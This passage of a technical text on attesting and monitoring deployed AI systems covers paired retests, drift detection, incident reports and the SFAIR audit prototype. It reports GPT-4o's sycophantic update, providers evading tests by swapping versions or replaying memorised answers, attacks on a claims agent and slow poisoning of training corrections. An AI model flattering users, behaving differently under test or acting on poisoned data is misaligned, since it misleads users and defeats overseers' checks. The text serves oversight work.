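McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. It ignores the images on which both versions are right or both are wrong. With b newly right and c newly wrong, the statistic is:

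```
(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 3.0
```

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so the vendor can't yet claim an improvement. The test doesn't show that the versions are equally good either. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to +2.6 points, which meets the plan's overall threshold of −2. This interval is more useful than the test for approving an update, because the hospital mainly needs to know how much worse the new version might be.

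The results for a single machine may differ from the overall result. Suppose 333 of the urgent images come from the second machine, and that 3 of these are newly right and 12 newly wrong. The share found on that machine has fallen by 2.7 points, and the lower end of the interval is −5.0. Because this is below the −4 threshold, the vendor can't release the candidate, even though its overall score rose. A radiologist should also look at the newly missed images, because they may have something in common that the plan doesn't cover.

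Some of the claims agent's flips will be random, since the same version can give different answers to the same letter. The supplier should run the old version several times on the same letters to measure how often its answers change, and then compare that rate with the rate of flips between the old and new versions.

A published update shows how easily a paired test can mislead. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe the second version of Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for a scarring disease of the lungs. The researchers, some of whom work for its manufacturer, developed it under a change plan. The update added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the inputs. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

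| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| Other patients whom it classified correctly | 188 of 217 | 191 of 217 |
| Patients whom it called positive | 63 | 63 |

The two versions disagreed on ten patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a McNemar p-value of 1.00, which fits a comparison of how many positive and negative calls each version made. Those numbers were the same for both versions, but this does not show that they perform equally well. The figures imply that the later version was newly right on eight patients and newly wrong on two, for which an exact test gives p = 0.11. The improvement is still not significant, but the evidence for it is stronger than a p-value of 1.00 suggests. An attester should always ask what the "newly right" count refers to.

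The plan allowed sensitivity, the share of diseased patients identified, to be up to 10 percentage points lower than before. Version 2 easily met this, as the interval for its change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. The margin is wide for a device that started at 41%, although a separate requirement was that sensitivity exceed 30%. The comparison is good evidence that the update preserved earlier performance, but it provides no evidence about current scanners and patients because the scans came from patients enrolled between 2005 and 2018.

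If a candidate fails, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not to make the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as damaged image files. This exception is reasonable, but a vendor could abuse it by finding a reason to discard every bad result. The attester should therefore see every run, including discarded ones.

Using the same test set for years causes a similar problem. Suppose a vendor trains 20 equally good candidates with independent errors and picks the one that scores best on 1,000 images. If each has a true rate of 94%, the winner will appear about 1.4 points better than it is. The vendor should choose among candidates on other data and send only one to the final test. Ideally, an outside party also keeps the test images and replaces some each year.

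### Small steps that add up

Many small approved steps can add up to a large untested change, as with the ten updates that each lowered performance by half a percentage point. The plan therefore requires comparing each update with both version 3.1 and the latest release, as the FDA also recommends.

Comparing each release only with the original would not be enough. Suppose the third release finds 97% of urgent images and the fourth only 94%. The fourth matches the original, version 3.1, but a hospital that upgrades from the third will miss 30 more of every 1,000 urgent images.

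The domain of use can drift in the same way. Each new X-ray machine may give results equivalent to those of the machine added before it, even though the tenth gives clearly worse results than the first. The vendor should compare every new machine with the two original ones. The limits on resolution and brightness also help by stopping the domain from expanding indefinitely.

Changes can also interact. Suppose the vendor shows that version 3.1 works with a third machine and, separately, that a retrained model works with the first two. Neither test covers the retrained model on the third machine, which is what a new customer would use. Ten optional changes allow 1,024 combinations, far too many to test in advance. Testing the combination in each release is enough, as long as the vendor doesn't assume that separately approved changes are safe together.

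US law has a similar safeguard for competing products. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. It can use a modified version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a new submission.

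### Reusing an earlier proof

Repeating the robustness proofs after each retraining can take a lot of computation. Incremental verification avoids some of it by reusing parts of the earlier proof. An example is the small network from the discussion of interval bounds, whose margin was m = h1 + h2 − 1, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2). For inputs within 0.3 of (1, 0), interval bounds were inconclusive on the whole square but proved the property after one split at x2 = 0.

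Suppose an update reduces the weight of h1 from 1 to 0.98. A tool that starts again would first try the whole square, get a bound of −0.208 and have to split. An incremental tool goes straight to the two halves of the old proof:

```
x2 from 0 to 0.3:    0.98 × 0.4 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.092
x2 from −0.3 to 0:   0.98 × 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.086
```

Both bounds are above zero, so the property holds for the new network. If the weight had fallen to 0.8, the bound for the second half would be −0.04, and the tool would have to split that half again. It would then find a proof, because the network would still be robust there. The guarantee is as strong as before because the tool recalculates every bound with the new weights and reuses only its earlier division of the problem.

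Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues applied this idea in 2023 in a tool called IVAN. On average, IVAN was 3.8 times as fast as verification from scratch on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and 2.4 times as fast on small image classifiers. Another approach, differential verification, bounds how much the outputs of the old and new networks can differ. If the old margin is at least 0.1 and the difference is at most 0.032, as in this example with the 0.98 weight, the new margin is at least 0.068.

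These methods work best when the new network closely resembles the old one, for example after a slight reduction in precision. Retraining usually changes every weight, so reusing the old splits may save little time. Even a fourfold speed-up doesn't make verification feasible for a large language model, and the new proof covers only the same kind of property as the old one. For the X-ray classifier, the vendor can keep the record of splits with the evidence and try reusing it first, but should allow enough time for a full verification run.

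### Systems that learn during operation

If the classifier learned from radiologists' corrections while in use, updates could take effect without anyone reviewing them first. The FDA is willing to consider plans for such automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them. Three controls can reduce the risk.

The safest way to bound updates is to restrict learning to changes the vendor can test completely beforehand. For example, the weights could stay frozen while the software adjusts the cut-off between 0.65 and 0.75 in steps of 0.01. This allows only eleven settings, so the vendor can test them all and include the range in the manifest. Limiting how far the weights may move is a much weaker bound, because small changes in the weights can have large effects on behaviour.

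**Approval gates.** If the weights change, the software should train a separate copy and leave the version in use unchanged. The copy can process live images without affecting the queue, and it replaces the current version only after it passes the tests and someone approves it. Frequent updates give inadequate versions more chances to pass. Suppose the software produces an inadequate candidate every week, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one inadequate version passes within a year is 93%. To keep that yearly risk at about 5%, each test can have only about a 0.1% chance of passing an inadequate version. A test that allows no failures then needs 692 cases instead of 299 to support a failure rate below 1%, and it needs fresh cases every week. Monthly or half-yearly updates are usually more realistic.

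The gate also has to detect slow poisoning of the corrections. An attacker could add a few false corrections each week, so that every new version differs only slightly from the last and passes. Comparing each new version with the original makes this harder, as does testing on images labeled by radiologists who have no part in the corrections.

The hospital should keep an attested fallback version that does not learn and can take over if the current one fails. Fibresolve has a different kind of fallback, using its first version whenever a patient's lung capacity is missing. Lung capacity was missing for 29 of the study's 300 patients, and only eight of those 29 had the disease, so the study provides little evidence of how well the fallback works. A hospital should test its fallback on current images at every release, because an unused version can go out of date unnoticed.

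Restoring old weights may not undo an attack. If poisoned corrections remain in the training data, the next update will train the model on them again, so the vendor has to restore the data as well. An attacker might also trigger a rollback to bring back a weakness that a later version had fixed. The vendor should remove versions with known serious flaws from the list of permitted fallbacks, and let the hospital process images in order of arrival if no safe version is left.

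If a system learns separately at each hospital, the vendor has more versions to test. Forty hospitals with weekly updates would produce 2,080 a year, each with its own hash and test results. Unless the vendor can test them all, it should collect the corrections centrally and release the same frozen version to every hospital.

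## Monitoring, renewing and withdrawing an attestation

A release that passes its retest can stop meeting its claim within months, even if the supplier doesn't change it. New scanners change the input data, and fraudsters share wording that gets invoices paid, so the attacks in December are better than the ones the testers tried in August. A component the supplier rents may also change under the same name.

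This happened to the free version of ChatGPT on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI updated the model behind it and still called it GPT-6 Luna. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's own safety report showed that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of its measures. The length-adjusted score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The new version still made fewer errors than the model OpenAI had offered in August. OpenAI published these results, but a clinic that had recorded only the name "GPT-6 Luna" would have had no reason to look for them.

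Suppliers have no established monitoring method to follow. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST. They found that good practice and validated methods are only beginning to emerge, and that how often to monitor is still an open question. The ISO draft does set a principle for frozen networks. The organisation must regularly collect data that represent actual use, test the network on them against the same thresholds as before release, and choose the frequency according to the risk.

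### Four checks and the faults they miss

| Check | How often | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, by comparing hashes with the manifest | At every start and every hour | An edited prompt or a replaced weights file | A new scanner, or anything outside the manifest |
| Input drift | Daily | Images or letters unlike those in the tests | Familiar inputs whose correct answer has changed |
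| Sampled performance | Weekly, with late labels | More wrong decisions, whatever the cause | Rare failures, and faults newer than the labels |
| Attack reports and planted attacks | Continuously | Known attacks that succeed | New attacks that nobody has noticed |

Comparing hashes costs almost nothing, and a mismatch is hardly ever a false alarm.

To detect input drift, the hospital can record each image's brightness, size and source machine, and compare the week's figures with those of the test set. This comparison needs no labels, so it can raise an alarm the same day. It would not help an insurer that stopped covering hail damage, because the correct decisions would change while the letters about hail looked the same. It would also miss one malicious letter among 1,200 claims a day, because a single letter would barely change the averages.

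Checking a random sample of decisions against the correct answers is more direct, but the answers arrive late. A radiologist may report on an X-ray within a day, while an insurer may need months to discover an invented accident. Detection takes even longer when the relevant cases are rare. If a hospital takes 500 chest X-rays a week and 2% are urgent, it gets only ten urgent images. Detecting a fall from 94% to 89% in the share flagged, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, takes about 171 urgent images, or 17 weeks. Complaints can't replace the sample, because a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses will write again, but one who receives €300 too much probably won't.

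Attack reports come from filter logs, customers and researchers. A month without reports may mean that nobody attacked, or that attacks succeeded unnoticed. The supplier can therefore plant 20 claims a week containing attacks that the agent resisted in August. If one now succeeds, a defence has stopped working.

### False alarms and delay

Suppose the insurer tests its sampled error rate every week at the 5% level, so that a week in which nothing has changed still has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. If nothing changes all year, 52 independent tests have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^52), and they raise 2.6 on average. A dashboard with 20 independent tests at this level would raise at least one in 64% of weeks, and the staff would soon stop reading it.

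Testing at the 0.1% level lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm to 5%, but a real deterioration takes longer to detect. To compare the options, the insurer can convert each week's error rate into a score z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the usual rate. If the rate is normally 5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a week at 7% has a score of 2.

A sequential test uses the evidence from earlier weeks instead of judging each week alone. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S:

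```
S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)      alarm if S > 5
```

In ordinary weeks, subtracting 0.5 keeps pulling the total back to zero. If the error rate rises permanently by one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 a week until it crosses the limit. These are the results if the scores are independent and normally distributed:

| Rule | At least one false alarm in a year | Average delay after a rise of 1 standard deviation | After a rise of 3 |
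|---|---|---|---|
| Each week at the 5% level | 93% | 3.9 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| Each week at the 0.1% level | 5% | 55 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| CUSUM | about 5% | 10 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The strict weekly test is nearly useless against slow drift, though it detects a sudden failure slightly faster than CUSUM. An insurer can run both tests if it accepts a yearly false-alarm risk of at most about 10%. The insurer can also check four times as many decisions each week, which halves the standard deviation. The same deterioration then equals two standard deviations, and CUSUM detects it in four weeks.

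The right level also depends on what happens after an alarm. A 5% level is fine if someone only has to read 50 recent decisions, but an alarm at that level would be a bad reason to switch the agent off.

### Three services that got worse

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the servers that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, some requests began reaching servers configured for much longer inputs. This misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first. After a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, it affected 16% in the worst hour. On 25 August, a misconfiguration made some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, new code exposed a compiler fault that could discard the most likely next token.

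Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not tell these reports from ordinary complaints until the reports increased later in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

OpenAI's case involved a new version of the model itself, an update to GPT-4o released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off,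 but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night and on the Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

A case from 2026 is better documented in one respect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces each problem with its coding assistant to a dated change outside the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. It had undone all three changes by 20 April. Anthropic had tested the added line internally for weeks and found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

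InfoQ (2026) adds that staff had been using different builds from the public one. It also reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the assistant had begun to do less research before editing code. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but customers who keep logs can apparently collect evidence that the provider lacks.

The table gives an estimate of what each check would have found if a customer had run it. The test consists of the 200 letters that the claims agent's supplier sends every morning.

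| Fault | Hash check | Behavioural test | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouted requests | Weights match; settings differ only if the customer checks the server that answered | One or two of 200 letters affected at first, about 32 in the worst hour | Early but contradictory |
| Claude, foreign characters | Changed settings, if the manifest lists them | Easy to find by checking for unexpected characters | Obvious examples |
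| GPT-4o update | New weights, at once | Nothing without a test for flattery | Clear within two days |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Weights match; prompt, settings and program differ | A small drop, if the test is broad enough | Came before Anthropic could reproduce the faults |

A hash of the weights alone would have detected only the GPT-4o update. A full manifest would have detected most of the faults on the first day, but it would also have flagged every harmless release, so a behavioural test is needed to establish whether a change matters.

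ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), which is partly why user reports exposed its fault quickly. An insurer with 1,200 claims a day can't expect its customers to find a subtle fault over a weekend.

### SFAIR

A provider that wants to keep its attestation has a reason to look good during tests. *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Elahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SFAIR, a research prototype that lets a regulator repeat tests without announcing them. The regulator keeps a copy of the approved system, and at random times SFAIR sends the same randomly chosen inputs to the copy and the deployed system.

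SFAIR first compares the confidence scores that the deployed system and its copy give to 100 inputs, and continues only if the scores are identical. It then tests accuracy, fairness, speed and robustness, with 100 inputs for each. Every input counts as passed or failed, and the overall score is the average pass rate out of 100. The deployed system keeps its approval if its results match those of the copy. A separate program on the provider's machine monitors the system's files, the operating system and the software libraries for changes.

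The threat model includes a provider that swaps versions between tests or replays stored answers, a cloud company that tampers with the system, outside hackers, and an AI system whose behaviour has changed. Elahi and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, sophisticated physical attacks, tampering in the hardware supply chain and attacks on availability. The last exclusion matters because a provider could block an inconvenient test, so a regulator should treat a missed test as a failed one.

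The researchers tried SFAIR on an open-source program that detects faces and classifies them by gender. In 500 tests of the unchanged program, the deployed and approved copies both had a mean score of 79.83. The researchers then retrained the deployed copy with 5% more images and switched off the identity check, which would otherwise have stopped the test. The retrained copy failed because its average score rose to 90.06, against 79.72 for the approved copy. The extra training images came from the same collection as the test images, which may explain part of the gain. SFAIR detected the change, but the experiment does not show that it can distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. Running SFAIR inside AMD's trusted execution environment added less than 1% to the average test time.

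Its protection against memorised answers is weaker than the paper suggests. A provider can see the inputs as they arrive and save the approved version's answers. Each test uses 100 of the 500 inputs for a property, so after 20 tests the provider would have seen about 99% of them. Elahi and colleagues calculate that nobody could guess which 100 will come next, but a provider with saved answers would not need to guess. The regulator therefore needs a steady supply of new inputs. The monitoring program also relies on file creation and modification times, which an administrator can reset, so hashes would be safer.

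The demand for identical scores would be hard to apply to language models, since rounding alone can change their outputs. Elahi and colleagues accept that very large systems may need a different approach, because a regulator can't easily keep a working copy of one.

### Expiry, suspension and revocation

An expiry date limits how long a fault can continue undetected. Different claims can have different dates. For the claims agent, the 1% claim could expire after six months because new attacks keep appearing, while the review of the €2,000 limit could last two years if the payment code and the routes to it stay the same. A renewal needs new evidence, not just a new signature under the August results. For a re-evaluation, ISO requires the organisation to repeat the original verification and validation and the tests made during operation, and to document how the network and its domain have changed.

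Some events require action before the attestation expires. The supplier and the insurer should agree in advance which events these are, because the supplier has a motive to delay during an incident.

| Event | Immediate action | What restores the attestation |
|---|---|---|
| A hash differs from the manifest | The key server refuses to release keys | Return to the attested version, or a new attestation |
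| Input drift raises an alarm | Staff examine 50 recent cases | A harmless explanation, or tests on the new inputs |
| The error rate crosses the strict limit | The attester suspends the claim for the affected type of case | A passed retest on fresh cases |
| Someone reproduces a working attack | The attester suspends the 1% claim, and staff sign all payments | A repaired version and a new attack search |
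| Nobody answers an alarm within an hour | The agent stops paying | A named person takes charge |

The last row follows advice from AESIA, which recommends automatic shutdown if the people responsible don't respond to an alert within a safe time.

Suspension is temporary and can cover part of the scope, such as one model of X-ray machine, while withdrawal is permanent. Neither affects a running server, so someone also has to delete the version's reference values at the verifier to stop that version from obtaining a new key. A server that already holds a key can keep using it, so keys should expire after about an hour.

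Relying parties need a way to learn when an attestation they hold is no longer valid. The attester can sign a status list every day. If the insurer can't get a current list, it should treat the attestation as suspended, because otherwise an attacker could keep a withdrawn attestation in use by blocking the connection. However, a breakdown at the attester can then stop payments.

If a signing key is stolen, the supplier has to revoke it. However, manifests signed before the theft may be genuine, and the thief can backdate false ones. A public log such as Sigstore's shows which signatures existed before the theft. Without such a record, the supplier has to sign every valid manifest again with a new key.

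After a rollback, the restored version needs a valid attestation of its own, and it may not reach all customers at the same time. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September 2025 but did not finish rolling it out on Amazon's platform until 18 September. A notice to relying parties should therefore name the platform, the version's hash, which of the attestation's claims are affected and the earliest date the fault could have begun. The insurer needs that date to find the decisions it has to review. Five days of faulty operation would mean re-examining about 6,000 insurance claims.

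Providers can be slow or vague about such notices. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced its April update in advance and that its release notes had lacked detail.

### Urgent patches

When someone publishes a working attack on the claims agent, the insurer can either keep running the attested version, with its known vulnerability, during the three-week retest, or install a new filter immediately and run an unattested version. Rolling back to an older version doesn't help if it has the same vulnerability.

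The insurer can compare the costs of its options. Suppose the attack works in one attempt out of five, fraudsters make 30 attempts a day, each success costs €2,000, and staff time costs €40 an hour.

| Option | Cost per day | Over 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version unchanged | 6 wrongful payments, €12,000 | €252,000 |
| Shut the agent down; staff decide 1,200 claims at 10 minutes each | 200 hours, €8,000 | €168,000 |
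| Restrict the patched agent; staff check and sign each decision in 2 minutes | 40 hours, €1,600 | €33,600 |
| Approve the patched agent provisionally, if 1 attack in 50 still works | 0.6 wrongful payments, €1,200 | €25,200 |

Provisional approval is the cheapest option here only because the table assumes that the patch works. At 30 attacks a day, it costs less than restricted operation if fewer than about 2.7% of them succeed. The supplier can show at 95% confidence that the success rate is below that figure by running 111 independent tests with no successful attack, which is perhaps a day's work. The result would cover only the published trick and the variants that the testers tried.

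The insurer can therefore start with restricted operation and lift the restriction if the short test succeeds. The signatures limit the damage even if the filter doesn't work, provided that the staff check the invoices instead of approving whatever the agent proposes. Before the patched version starts, someone should also compare the two manifests to confirm that only the filter has changed, and run ordinary letters through the filter to check that it doesn't block honest customers.

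The provisional statement should give the new hash and list the tests that are still missing. It should expire after 21 days without automatic renewal, because otherwise the supplier has little reason to finish the full retest.

Shutdown makes sense when a mistake can't be reversed or when people can easily take over the work. If the hospital shut down the X-ray classifier, radiologists would still read every image, but urgent patients would immediately lose their place at the front of the queue. If an attacker needs access to the hospital's internal network to exploit the flaw, the hospital may protect more patients by keeping the classifier running, tightening access to the images and having a radiologist briefly check each unflagged image as it arrives.
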